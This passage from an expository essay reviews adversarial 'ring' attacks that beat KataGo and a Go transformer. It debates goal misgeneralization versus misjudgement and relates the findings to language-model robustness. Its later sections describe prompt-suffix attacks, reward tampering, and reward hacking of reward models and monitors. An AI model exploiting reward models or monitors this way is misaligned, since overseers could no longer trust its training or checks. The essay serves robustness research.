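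The programs that have lost to rings share several features, including a convolutional network. (Tencent hasn't published FineArt's design, but it is probably similar.) Each layer of a convolutional network passes information only between nearby points. The hypothesis is that the network therefore learns a local rule for whether a group is safe, which works for ordinary groups but fails on large rings. Wu's idea that KataGo counts the same liberties or eyes twice is one version of this hypothesis.

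A network with few layers can't take in the whole board. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a download page for specialized networks, one 6-block network has this limitation and may be unusually weak when very large groups are in danger.

A transformer has no such limit, because it uses attention. It divides the board into pieces, such as single points, and updates each piece i using all the others:

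new(i) = Σ a(i, j) × v(j), where a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) ÷ Σ exp(s(i, k))

Here v(j) is the information from piece j, and s(i, j) is a score for how relevant j is to i. The network learns how to compute both. The weights a(i, j) add up to 1, so each piece receives a weighted average of information from the entire board. A single layer can therefore carry information from a stone on one side of a ring to a stone on the other side.

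If convolution causes the weakness, a transformer trained the same way should evaluate rings much better, and a newly trained attacker should either fail or win by some other method. If the transformer also loses to rings, convolution can't be a necessary cause.

The prediction could be wrong, because although attention makes a local rule unnecessary, a transformer could still learn one by giving nearly all the weight to neighbouring points. Before the experiment, Wu said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

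### Building the transformer program

Nobody had yet trained a transformer to play Go at a professional level. Two other groups had trained transformers or hybrids for Go, but on games played by people or by convolutional programs. A network trained on a convolutional program's games might learn that program's mistakes, so Tseng and colleagues started from random weights and trained the transformer only on self-play games. The network had 16 layers and took 563 V100 GPU-days to train.

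*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes three tests of the vision transformer's strength. Based on games against KataGo, its estimated Elo rating was 3,877 with 32,768 visits per move, about level with Shin Jin-seo's 3,863 in May 2024. On the KGS server, it ranked among the top players and beat several KataGo bots. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals.

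The first professional, Yilun Yang (7 dan), lost to the transformer by 12 points. The second, Ryan Li (4 dan), won his first game after starting the flying dagger, the complicated opening that other Go programs used to misplay. The transformer fell behind early and never recovered. Li agreed to avoid that opening in the rematch, and the transformer won a close game by 4 points.

The transformer was much weaker than KataGo at equal search. The December 2023 KataGo network becomes superhuman at 64 visits, while the transformer needed 32,768, or 512 times as many, to reach the level of the best humans. Much of this gap comes from training, since that KataGo network was trained with about 59 times as much compute. Wu's original convolutional network is a fairer comparison because it took a similar amount, 513 GPU-days. Interpolating between earlier estimates of its rating gives roughly 4,200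 at 32,768 visits, some 300 points above the transformer. This difference is approximate because the two estimates come from different chains of matches, but it agrees with Tseng and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer was slower to train.

### The ring attack still works

Tseng and colleagues first tried the original cyclic adversary without further training. It won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. As with its few wins against ELF OpenGo, an adversary this weak at ordinary Go could hardly have won any games without exploiting a flaw. Its sample wins on the project's website were by between 86.5 and 130.5 points, about what one would expect from capturing a large ring.

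The researchers then trained the adversary against the transformer for about 400 more GPU-days. The adversary won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, the same setting the transformer had used against the professionals.

The retrained adversary usually fills the edges of the board with its own stones and leaves the transformer a huge centre. The transformer's ring and the stones inside it end up filling most of that centre. In one game, the adversary had built its inner group by move 49, but the transformer did not finish surrounding it until move 248. The transformer captured the inner group at move 255, which would often save the ring, but the adversary played back into the space and built a second inner group. By move 283 the transformer could no longer save its ring, and the adversary captured it at move 335 and won by 82.5 points.

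Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand, again at 65,536 visits. By move 56 he had a square inner group like those in some of the original adversary's wins. He gave the surrounding groups plenty of liberties, as in his big-ring win over KataGo. After move 208 the transformer could no longer save its ring, and it resigned at move 244.

As with the original adversary, the compute figures alone would be poor evidence of a flaw. The retrained adversary took 2,632 GPU-days to train, including its earlier training against KataGo. That is more than four times the compute used to train the transformer, and the last stage alone took nearly three-quarters as much as the transformer. The better evidence is that the adversary searched only 600 positions per move, won by capturing rings, and could already win some games against the transformer before training against one.

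Tseng and colleagues also found that the transformer misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11. Rings on such a board have to be fairly short, so the mistake isn't caused only by information having too far to travel.

### What the result rules out

The experiment shows that convolution is not necessary for the weakness. The project's website makes the slightly stronger claim that convolutional networks are not the root cause. This does not strictly follow, since KataGo might misjudge rings because of convolution and the transformer for some other reason. But that would be quite a coincidence, especially since an adversary trained only against KataGo could beat the transformer unmodified.

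In the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, one commenter withdrew an earlier guess that convolutions might be inherently vulnerable, but noted that the attack on the transformer looks distinctly different, so the original attack might still have been "convolutional" in some sense. Wu argued that the difference means little, because the kind of ring an adversary learns to make depends partly on chance. The unmodified adversary occasionally beat the transformer with its original style of attack, which supports Wu's view.

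The result counts less against Wu's broader explanation. In his comment on *Go has been un-solved*, he attributed the vulnerability to a combination of convolutional networks and scarce data. The experiment replaced the convolutional network but did not address the scarcity of data, because the transformer learned from self-play games in which vulnerable rings were presumably as rare as in KataGo's.

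The transformer's loss to a professional in the flying dagger opening also suggests that its weaknesses come from its training data. KataGo's developers had added positions to KataGo's training to correct its weakness in this opening, as they later did for rings, but the transformer never saw those positions. However, one loss in a difficult opening is weak evidence.

Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would judge rings correctly. Their network had only 16 layers and far less training than KataGo. They suspect that AlphaZero-style self-play causes the weakness, but say the cause could be deep learning more generally. Changing only the type of network can't show which is the cause.

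### A hybrid network

A research group at Academia Sinica in Taiwan got more encouraging results by combining the two designs. *ResTNet* (2024) introduced their hybrid as a defence against adversarial policies. In a later version of the work, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, put more weight on its general playing strength. (This is a different Wu from KataGo's creator.)

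The researchers first compared arrangements of six blocks, each either convolutional (R) or transformer (T), on a 9-by-9 board. Each network trained on a million self-play games and then played 2,000 games against four small KataGo networks, with two seconds per move.

| Blocks, in order | Milliseconds per evaluation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| RRRRRR | 3.1 | 54.6% |
| RRTRRT | 4.6 | 60.8% |
| TRRRRT | 4.6 | 43.9% |
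| TTTTTT | 8.1 | 39.9% |

The pure transformer did worst of these four, partly because it could evaluate less than 40% as many positions as the convolutional network in the same time. But speed can't explain the difference between the two hybrids, which are equally fast. Ju and colleagues conclude that a network should pick out local patterns before combining information from across the board.

For the full-size board, the researchers trained two 10-block networks on a million games by strong human amateurs. One was entirely convolutional, and the other had transformer blocks in place of three of the convolutional ones. They took one position, with a ring already on the board, from each of 24 games that the original cyclic adversary had played against KataGo. The adversary played each position 30 times against each network. The convolutional network lost 70.4% of its 720 games, and the hybrid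 lost 23.9%.

The hybrid also predicted more accurately which player would end up owning the ring. The networks gave each point a value between −1 and 1, and the mean squared error fell from 2.58 to 1.07. A network that output 0 ("undecided") everywhere would have an error of 1, and one that was always confidently wrong would have an error of 4. Although the hybrid's average error was still about as large as if it had output 0 everywhere, it was probably right about most of the rings and badly wrong about the others, which would fit with its losing about a quarter of the games.

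Ladders, which can also run across the whole board, gave a similar result. Ju and colleagues froze each network and trained a small extra output to predict whether the stones in a ladder would escape. On a set of positions where the stones escaped half the time, its accuracy was 59.2% with the convolutional network and 80% with the hybrid. The hybrid's main layers had evidently learned more about ladders.

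These results suggest that attention helps, but they don't show that the hybrid is safe. Ju and colleagues tested it only against an adversary that had trained against KataGo, and they leave other adversarial strategies to future research. KataGo's repaired networks did even better in that kind of test, but each then lost to a newly trained attacker. The hybrid's test also used only 24 starting positions, so its loss rate might be quite different on other rings. Tseng and colleagues describe an early version of the hybrid as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable.

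The improvement might also be smaller in a deeper network. Ten convolutional blocks can pass information only about 20 points, compared with about 80 in KataGo's 2022 network. Attention may have helped the small network mainly by letting it combine information from the whole of a large ring. KataGo's network could already do that and still evaluated such rings incorrectly.

The convolutional network in this comparison learned from human games rather than from self-play, yet it lost 70% of its games from ring positions. This is some evidence that self-play is not necessary for the weakness, although the network's shallowness might explain the losses instead. Large vulnerable rings are rare in both human games and self-play games. Of the remaining explanations, a shortage of examples best fits the results for the transformer, the hybrid and KataGo's partial repair.

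### Transformers in KataGo itself

By 2026, transformers had become competitive with convolutional networks at ordinary Go. The May release notes for KataGo 1.16.5 list experimental support for training them, though the program couldn't yet use them to play. When AI Sensei switched to KataGo's transformer network that summer, it kept the same number of playouts per move and reported significantly stronger analysis at essentially the same speed. If that report is accurate, Tseng and colleagues' transformer played weakly at equal search because of how they built and trained it, not because of an inherent limit of the design.

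Apparently no one has trained a new adversary against the new network. Even if the network withstood one, attention might not be the reason, because KataGo's training data has included ring positions. A clean test would train a deep convolutional network and a deep transformer on the same games, with no added ring positions, and then train a new adversary against each. Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary against their transformer but had no matching convolutional network for comparison. Ju and colleagues compared matching networks without training new adversaries.

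## Whether KataGo's goal or its judgement failed

The attempts to repair KataGo all treated its losses as misjudgements of the board. Training might instead have given KataGo a goal other than winning, one that coincides with winning in normal games but not against these adversaries. The three kinds of attack provide different evidence about which explanation is correct.

| Attack | What KataGo misjudged | Does search help? | Can people use it? | What stopped it |
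|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Who wins if the game ends now | Yes, fully at 32 visits | Only against a bot set to pass early | A rule against early passes |
| Ring | Whether a looped group is safe | Partly; the attack still won 72% at 10 million visits | Yes, even against deep search | Nothing yet; training on rings stops known attackers |
| Gift | What follows from giving away two stones | Yes, mostly above 1,024 visits | Only against KataGo without search | Training on its positions stopped the known attacker |

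In all three cases, KataGo estimated that it was very likely to win, then made a mistake that an amateur would have avoided. Its self-play had included few or no such positions.

The attacks differ most in how many moves separate KataGo's mistake from its consequences. After KataGo passes wrongly, the adversary can end the game on its next move. In the gift attack, the consequences follow within two or three moves. A ring may be doomed for eight moves before the adversary captures it, and in one game against the May 2024 network the delay was 35 moves. This largely explains why search helps so much more against the pass and gift attacks than against the ring attack.

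The ring attack is also the only one that people can use reliably. The pass and gift attacks depend on KataGo choosing a particular bad move at the right moment. An adversary can predict that move by running KataGo's network. A person using the ring attack has more room for error, because KataGo overlooks the danger for many moves in a row.

### The objective and the estimates

KataGo's training measures winning exactly, because ordinary code counts the board at the end of each self-play game and records who won. Goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what the designers want, is therefore an unlikely explanation for the losses. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes misspecification from goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns the wrong goal even though the objective may be perfectly specified.

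The gift adversary's stalling during training was a clear case of misspecification, because the code rewarded it for unfinished games that it might have lost. Tseng and colleagues ended the stalling by giving such games a utility of −1.6, which is worse than the normal utility of about −1.35 for losing a game along with every point on the board.

That −1.35 also shows that the utility in KataGo's code depends slightly on the margin, so the program isn't maximizing only its chance of winning. But the weight on margin can't explain the losses, because KataGo usually loses about a hundred points as well as the game when its ring is captured.

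Only the learned parts of KataGo could be wrong. The value and policy heads both depend on information about the board that the earlier layers compute, such as which groups are alive. Nobody designed this internal description, and researchers can only infer it from the network's outputs and activations.

During the search, ordinary code rather than the network places the stones, removes captured groups and forbids illegal moves. Wang and colleagues explain in their description of the algorithm that if a line of play reaches the end of the game, the search uses the actual result instead of the value head's estimate. KataGo therefore always computes a move's effect on the board correctly, so its errors must come from misjudging how good the resulting position is or failing to examine the right moves.

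In the pass attack, an actual result can quickly correct an estimate. Suppose the value head gives KataGo a 0.995 chance of winning after it passes. If the opponent passes in reply in the next playout, the game ends and the search records a 0. The average for KataGo's pass drops to about 0.50. Two more playouts with the same ending lower it to about 0.25, and the search should then favor another move.

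In a ring game, the final score may be a hundred moves away, so the search usually has to reach a position that the network evaluates correctly, such as the one just after the ring is captured.

### What counts as a wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that keep their skills in a new environment but appear to optimize a reward other than the intended one. It contrasts this with a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

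Their main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, apparently because it had learned to move right.

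They also give a formal test, which compares two explanations of the agent's path τ:

P(τ, agent) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R), and P(τ, device) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d)

The first sum covers rewards R that the agent might be optimizing. The second covers "devices" d, which are fixed rules of behaviour with no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent gets little reward in the new environment and its behaviour is, on average, more likely under the rewards than under the devices.

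The researchers tried the test on a small grid. One policy kept going to where its target had been in training, and the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was goal-directed. Another got stuck when the researchers moved its starting point, and the test gave it a probability of only about 0.07.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting; otherwise, the failure counts as one of capability. They call a system capable of a task if it needs little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch.

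In one of their examples, an agent learns to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway, even though it could observe the negative rewards it received. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. They count only the first failure as goal misgeneralization.

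Their definition depends on behaviour and doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything. We can therefore ask whether KataGo has the wrong goal without settling whether a Go program can have desires.

### The definitions applied to one game

In the annotated ring game that KataGo lost by 83.5 points, it had the better position from move 9 and could still have won until move 189. Nothing up to that point suggests that it had a goal other than winning.

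KataGo then played elsewhere instead of saving the ring, which makes sense if the ring is safe but loses if it isn't.

This game meets Langosco and colleagues' formal test if the test is taken literally. KataGo got a low reward, and its moves are much easier to explain by some goal than by none. But the same is true of any good player who loses to a better one, because the possible rewards in the first sum include the intended one. Skilful behaviour that earns little reward is good evidence of a wrong goal in CoinRun, where there is no opponent, but in Go the player may have had the intended goal and simply lost.

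The less formal part of their definition is more useful here because it requires the agent to appear to optimize a different reward. No such reward is obvious from the game. KataGo didn't sacrifice the ring for territory, and it lost heavily on points. The most plausible alternative goal is a high estimate from its own value head.

The answer under Shah and colleagues' condition depends on how one defines the task. If the task is to beat the original cyclic adversary, KataGo was capable of it. In the first of the nine rounds of attack and defence, the 2022 network's results against that adversary levelled off after 14 GPU-days of further training, less than a thousandth of the 21,681 GPU-days that Tseng and colleagues estimate the network had taken to train.

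If the task is defined more broadly, as handling rings in general, KataGo's failure was one of capability. Its training between December 2022 and May 2024 took roughly 18,400 GPU-days and included ring positions, yet a new ring attacker won 75% of games against the resulting network at 4,096 visits.

The broader definition seems better because KataGo's users want it to judge rings correctly against any opponent, and beating one adversary may only require recognizing a few shapes.

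KataGo also doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between capabilities and goals. Langosco and colleagues write that, in reinforcement learning, these roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works and understanding what earns reward. KataGo's code supplies both exactly, at least within the search. KataGo had to learn the connection between them, which is how likely a position is to lead to a win, and this is the part that failed.

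### The case for a mistaken judgement

The simplest explanation is that KataGo plays to win but its network wrongly rates the ring as safe. This explains both its good play elsewhere on the board and its failure to defend the ring.

The effect of search supports this explanation. In most of the ten lost ring positions that researchers re-examined, KataGo found a winning move when it searched more, with the same objective and network. The five positions that KataGo still got wrong after a billion visits don't count against this explanation, since even extensive search may not correct a large enough mistake.

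KataGo's other predictions agree with its value head. In the pass games, the network predicted a huge winning margin just before it lost. If KataGo had been pursuing something other than winning, it might have predicted the loss correctly and passed anyway. The agent that followed the wrong bot was closer to that case, because it observed its reward falling.

The mistake is also a misjudgement of the board rather than a bias in KataGo's favour. The network evaluates each position for the player whose turn it is, and no input identifies which player is KataGo. When KataGo has just moved and predicts a win, the network has evaluated the position for the adversary and given the adversary almost no chance.

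KataGo's response to repair is further evidence. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent generalized much better when just 2% of its training levels had a randomly placed coin. The agent could already run, jump and avoid enemies, so it mainly had to learn where to go. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), another agent learned to pursue the coin by training further on the changed levels without reward information from them.

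In the nine rounds of attack and defence, about 10% of KataGo's training data came from games against an adversary, and new kinds of ring still beat it. If KataGo could already handle rings and only lacked the right goal, correcting the goal on some rings should have helped with many others. Instead, it learned one kind of ring at a time, which looks more like acquiring a missing skill.

The comparison with CoinRun is imperfect, though, because a ring can vary in many more ways than the position of a coin.

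### The case for a proxy goal

A system has a proxy goal when it pursues something other than the intended goal because the two usually go together. KataGo arguably has one, because its search favours moves that lead to high estimates of its chance of winning, and the actual result matters only if the search reaches the end of the game. KataGo therefore pursues high estimates in a fairly literal sense, but against the adversary a high estimate no longer means that it is winning.

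Langosco and colleagues expect learned proxies to correlate with the intended goal during training and to be easier to learn. A proxy may also be "denser", giving more frequent feedback. KataGo's estimate fits much of this description because it closely tracked winning in self-play and is available in every position, while the actual result comes only once per game.

The CoinRun experiments also show that a learned estimate can become a proxy. The agent had a value function, or critic, that estimated future reward, and a separate policy, or actor, that chose its moves. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there.

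The actor had learned something different and was evidently not just following the critic's mistaken estimate. The critic gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall at the end of the level, but when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right all 114 times that it got there.

A similar split between KataGo's policy and value heads is possible. To check for it, someone could compare the value head's estimates after the move that saves a ring and after KataGo's losing move. If the estimate were better after the saving move but the policy head gave that move almost no probability, the policy head would be mainly at fault. Apparently nobody has published this comparison.

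The proxy argument is most convincing when it's based on what the value head learned to predict. It trained on self-play games, so it learned how often KataGo beats KataGo from a given position, while users want to know whether KataGo can beat its current opponent. An estimate could be right for self-play, where neither side attacks the ring, but wrong against the adversary.

On this view, the training objective was also incomplete. Shah and colleagues distinguish the ideal objective, which the designers have in mind, from the design objective, which they use. KataGo's design objective defines a win exactly, but self-play rewards beating a particular opponent, while the ideal objective is to beat any opponent. The failure would then be partly a misspecification.

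However, the repair of KataGo suggests that its estimates were often wrong about self-play too. Self-play games that started from ring positions changed the network's predictions, so KataGo must have captured the rings in those games often enough to contradict its earlier estimates. The self-play explanation may still apply to positions much earlier in an attack, because KataGo playing as the attacker would probably never go on to surround the ring.

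### What could tell the two apart

Under either explanation, the program would usually behave the same way. A program that tries to win using a faulty estimate will choose the move with the highest estimate, and so will a program whose goal is a high estimate. Even a strong preference for building rings would not show which explanation is right, because a program trying to win might also build them if it misjudged them as safe.

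The predictions differ if a program can change its estimate without improving its position. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that reward tampering, in which a system interferes with its reward signal, can be a form of goal misgeneralization. A program whose goal was a high estimate in itself might alter its value head if it could. KataGo can only place a stone or pass, so its games can't show whether it would.

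A program could also raise or protect its estimate by avoiding searches that might lower it. Suppose KataGo could give up a few points to search longer before a move. If its goal were to win, it should do this in a ring position, where extra search often reveals the danger, but if its goal were a high estimate, it would do better to stop searching while the estimate was still 99%.

KataGo doesn't choose how long to search, because the user sets the number of visits. Within a search, it sends some playouts to neglected moves even if they are likely to lower its estimate, but only because its designers included an exploration bonus.

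No one appears to have tested a version of KataGo that can choose how much to search. The result of such a test might be hard to interpret, because the program would need some training in when to search, and rewarding it for wins could teach it to look for signs that its position is bad, whatever its original goal was.

Researchers could instead look inside the network by training a small extra output to predict from KataGo's activations whether a ring will be captured, as Ju and colleagues did for ladders with their own networks. If this output were accurate while the value head still rated the ring as safe, the network would contain the relevant information but not use it when choosing moves. That would resemble the agent that kept following the wrong bot despite seeing its negative rewards. If the extra output did no better than the value head, it would be more likely that the network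 lacks the judgement.

The existing evidence doesn't settle whether KataGo's goal or its judgement failed. Tseng and colleagues write that strong Go programs "fail to represent" cyclic shapes. This may be too strong, because some channels in KataGo's 2022 network react when a stone closes a ring, though perhaps only because the evaluation changes.

On present evidence, "mistaken judgement" describes KataGo's failure better than "wrong goal". KataGo often plays correctly when its search finds the consequences, its other predictions contain the same mistake, and training on some rings carries over poorly to others. The proxy explanation accurately describes how KataGo selects moves, but so far it predicts nothing about the program's play that the mistaken-judgement explanation doesn't also predict.

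### Whether KataGo has a coherent model of the board

KataGo's network may not consistently represent what makes a group safe, although calling the program mistaken about a ring suggests that it does. Research on other networks has found that a system can perform very well with an internal model that is only partly coherent.

The best-known evidence for coherent models comes from Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without ever showing it a board. It learned to do this almost perfectly. The researchers could read the state of the board from the network's activations, and when they edited those activations, its predictions changed to fit the edited board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network represented discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent,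 rather than as black or white.

The editing experiment shows that the network used its model of the board, but a network can have a usable model of some positions without a consistent model of the whole game.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed two tests of consistency. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, a network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should identify continuations that are possible after only one of them. An Othello network trained on random games did well on these tests, while one trained on championship games did badly.

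Researchers trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. The networks nearly always gave legal turns, but the street maps implied by their answers contained roads that don't exist. When the researchers forced some of the networks to take detours, those networks became much less reliable. An adversary does something similar to KataGo by steering it away from games like those it trained on.

Wang and colleagues' pairs of boards, with and without a closed ring, work much like the first of these tests. Closing the ring makes almost no difference to good play in these pairs, so a player with a consistent understanding of Go should evaluate both boards alike, but many KataGo networks didn't.

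Wu's check of the gift attack resembles the second test, because the network's raw output did not change under a superko rule that makes the recapture legal. KataGo thus treated different situations alike here, although it treated equivalent boards differently in the other case.

Both cases involve unusual positions, so they don't show that KataGo's understanding of ordinary Go is incoherent. Its network also needs an exact model less than the Othello and taxi networks do, because the search program keeps track of the board and enforces the rules. The network mainly has to summarize where a position is likely to lead.

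The contrast between random and championship Othello games may still be relevant. Strong players avoid many legal positions, so a network trained only on their games gets little evidence about those positions. KataGo's self-play included random noise, but the games were mostly between two strong and very similar players. The comparison is loose, since predicting legal moves is a different task from winning, and purely random games would teach a network very little about good play.

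Research from 2025 and 2026 has made it harder to infer that a network has a coherent model because it performs well. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the paths of planets. It predicted the orbits accurately, but when they trained it further to predict forces, the forces it predicted didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. They also found that Othello networks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. The networks had learned what they needed to predict the next move and less about the rest of the board.

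A network may also contain a good model but not act on it. This problem came up earlier with *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) and *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026).

KataGo's results fit Wu's view that such networks rely on many rules of thumb. If Wu is right, saying that KataGo "believes" a ring is safe is slightly misleading, because it may evaluate one ring correctly and another incorrectly even though a person would consider them the same problem.

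A larger version of the paired-board test could measure this. Researchers could generate thousands of pairs in which breaking the ring doesn't affect good play, then check how often KataGo's networks from before and after the repair evaluate both boards alike. If the repaired networks improved only on rings like those in their training data, the repair probably taught them exceptions. If they also improved on unfamiliar rings, they would have learned something closer to the general concept.

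## What the Go results imply for other AI systems

If KataGo lost because it misjudged the board, other learned systems may make similar mistakes in situations that were rare in their training. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in most real applications than in Go. They argue that Go should have been an unusually easy place to build a robust system, yet three reasonable defences failed.

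### Why Go looked like an easy case

Go programs play far better than people, but when Tseng and colleagues wrote in 2024, image classifiers and language models were still struggling to surpass people at many tasks. An attacker in Go can only make legal moves, while someone attacking a language model can type almost anything. The Go defenders also had a clear goal, because a person can easily explain to a novice how to stop the ring attack.

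A Go program can in principle both play well and be hard to exploit, since a perfect player would do both. Image classifiers, by contrast, usually get worse at recognizing ordinary images when researchers make them more robust. Gleave and McLean (2023), in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, call this a robustness tax. DensePure, one of the best defences of 2022, was provably right on 77.8% of test images when an attacker could make only a very small change to the pixels. The figure fell to 54.6% when the change could be three times as large, though still invisible to people. DensePure classified 84% of unaltered images correctly, an accuracy that undefended classifiers had reached four years earlier.

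Gleave and McLean, who worked on the Go research at FAR.AI, write that the team chose Go partly because they expected its programs to be unusually hard to exploit. A Go program is built specifically to resist an opponent, and search lets it check its network's initial evaluations.

The Go results are strongest as evidence that superhuman ability at a narrow task isn't enough to eliminate adversarial weaknesses. Researchers had known since 2013 that tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier, but it was possible that such weaknesses reflected limited ability and would disappear once systems matched or surpassed people. KataGo surpassed people by a wide margin and was still vulnerable. One example is enough to refute that idea, but predicting that other systems will be harder to protect than KataGo takes more evidence.

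### Whether Go programs are unusually vulnerable

That prediction depends on Go being favourable to robustness in the ways that matter most. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs might instead be unusually vulnerable, and there are some reasons to think so.

A Go game lasts hundreds of moves and the attacker makes half of them, so it has many chances to steer towards a position that the program misjudges. The attacker has few options on any one turn but can reach an enormous number of positions over a game. Misjudging one group can also lose the program the whole game, whereas in many other tasks a single error does little damage and someone can correct it later.

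Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused the weakness. If so, the Go results give less support to their prediction about other systems, at least for those that learn from large collections of human writing or photographs, which are much more varied than a program's games against itself. The concern remains, though, because image classifiers and language models also have adversarial weaknesses, which did not come from self-play.

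Attacks on strong programs in other games would help settle the question. Gleave and McLean proposed Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, as a target. They expected it to be harder to exploit than KataGo, because search with hand-written rules of thumb is enough for superhuman chess. Nobody appears to have published a trained attack on it or any other strong chess program.

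*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes a way to look for errors in Leela Chess Zero without training an opponent. Leela evaluates pairs of positions whose values should agree, such as a position and its mirror image, or the positions before and after a forced move. These pairs resemble the paired boards on which KataGo misjudged rings. The tests use 400,000 positions from a database of games and 200,000 artificial positions without pawns, in which rotating the board shouldn't change the value. A large disagreement proves that at least one evaluation is wrong, but an attacker would still need to reach such a position in a real game.

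*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test closer to the Go attacks, though apparently not on superhuman agents. Agents for a two-player game were trained by several methods and frozen, and then a new opponent was trained against each one. The methods included PSRO and league training, which also uses a population of opponents. Agents trained in these ways were mostly harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent, but every agent eventually lost more than half its games to its new opponent. That is a much lower bar than the 97% win rate against KataGo. The results suggest that population methods reduce this kind of weakness but don't remove it.

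### Whether larger language models are harder to fool

Language models provide a broader test, because researchers can compare models that differ mainly in size. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) compared models from two families, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Two of the researchers, Tseng and Gleave, had worked on both Go papers.

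In most of the tasks, a model had to sort text into one of two classes, for example whether an email was spam. Three automated attacks added a short string to the text to make the model change a correct answer. Howe and colleagues counted only examples the model had got right before the attack, so that they didn't mistake ordinary errors for successful attacks.

Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. On the task of judging whether a film review was positive, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against a model with 12 billion parameters. But on the spam task, increasing the model's size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack more successful. On the task of comparing the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference.

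Larger models did better on a test of whether they refuse harmful requests. Howe and colleagues think this is because the models had already received safety training, and larger models learn more from each example.

Their own adversarial training supports this explanation. In each round they attacked the current model, added the successful examples to its training data and trained it further. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds than small ones to become equally robust, but they used more compute overall because each round required more.

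The training carried over to some new attacks but not others. When the researchers moved the added string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones kept less. When they put it at the beginning, no model resisted reliably. KataGo's training on rings had a similar limit, since attackers could still beat it with a different shape.

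Howe and colleagues also measured how much compute an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender does more adversarial training. For each size of model, the relationship on the spam task was roughly

attack compute = k × (defence compute)^s, with s less than 1.

Suppose s were 0.5. If the defender used four times as much compute, the attacker would need only twice as much to keep up. An attacker who also used four times as much would do better than before. So at every size tested, attackers gained if both sides increased their compute by the same factor.

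However, the constant k was higher for larger models, so attacking them took more compute for the same amount of defence. Howe and colleagues say that if this trend continues, defending a large enough model could take less compute than attacking it. This is a reason for optimism that the Go experiments don't provide, but the prediction extrapolates from models much smaller than today's leading ones.

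Later studies disagree about the effect of size, partly because they test different things. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found a steady improvement in image models:

success rate of attacks (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(number of parameters).

By this formula, a model ten times larger is fooled about 13 percentage points less often. But the formula is based on an average that includes random changes, blurred or otherwise degraded images, and drawings of familiar objects. These test how well a model copes with unusual inputs. KataGo faced an opponent that had studied it and picked the inputs most likely to fool it, which is harder to withstand.

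*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested 21 language models, most of them small, and found that larger models were generally more robust when an attacker tampered with their prompts. Models that scored below 70% on untouched prompts could tolerate almost no tampering, so part of the improvement came from being able to do the task at all. There were exceptions, such as a model with 1.3 billion parameters that tolerated less tampering than one from the same family with 590 million.

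*Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found that larger models were not reliably more resistant to attacks. When its attacks changed the wording of test questions, the largest model in a family sometimes lost much more accuracy than the smaller ones. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) studied systems that search for relevant documents and found that their resistance to attacks changed predictably with size only after adversarial training.

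Together, these studies suggest that larger models benefit more from adversarial training, but that size alone does not reliably protect a model. Tseng and colleagues make a more pessimistic prediction from the Go results, but none of these studies directly tests it, because none compares how hard it is to make a language model and a Go program equally robust.

### Reward models and monitors as victims

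In all these experiments, someone set out to attack the system. Gleave and McLean are more worried about a case in which nobody does.

Developers can't write code that scores an answer to a question as exactly as code scores a Go board. They therefore often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Its training reduces

−log σ(R(preferred answer) − R(rejected answer)),

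where R is the reward model's score and σ turns the difference into a probability. The developers then train a language model to maximize

average R(answer) − β × KL(language model, starting model).

The second term penalizes the language model for moving too far from its starting point.

This arrangement resembles victim-play. The reward model stays fixed for a stretch of training, like the frozen copy of KataGo, while the language model tries many answers and learns from the scores. If the reward model gives high scores to some kind of bad answer, training can push the language model towards it, even if the model has no intent to deceive. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the penalty in the formula partly serves to limit it.

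Gleave and McLean generalize this to any "helper" system that developers use to train or check a "main" system. They subjectively rate the danger by how easily the main system could exploit the helper and how strongly its training encourages it to.

| Use of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
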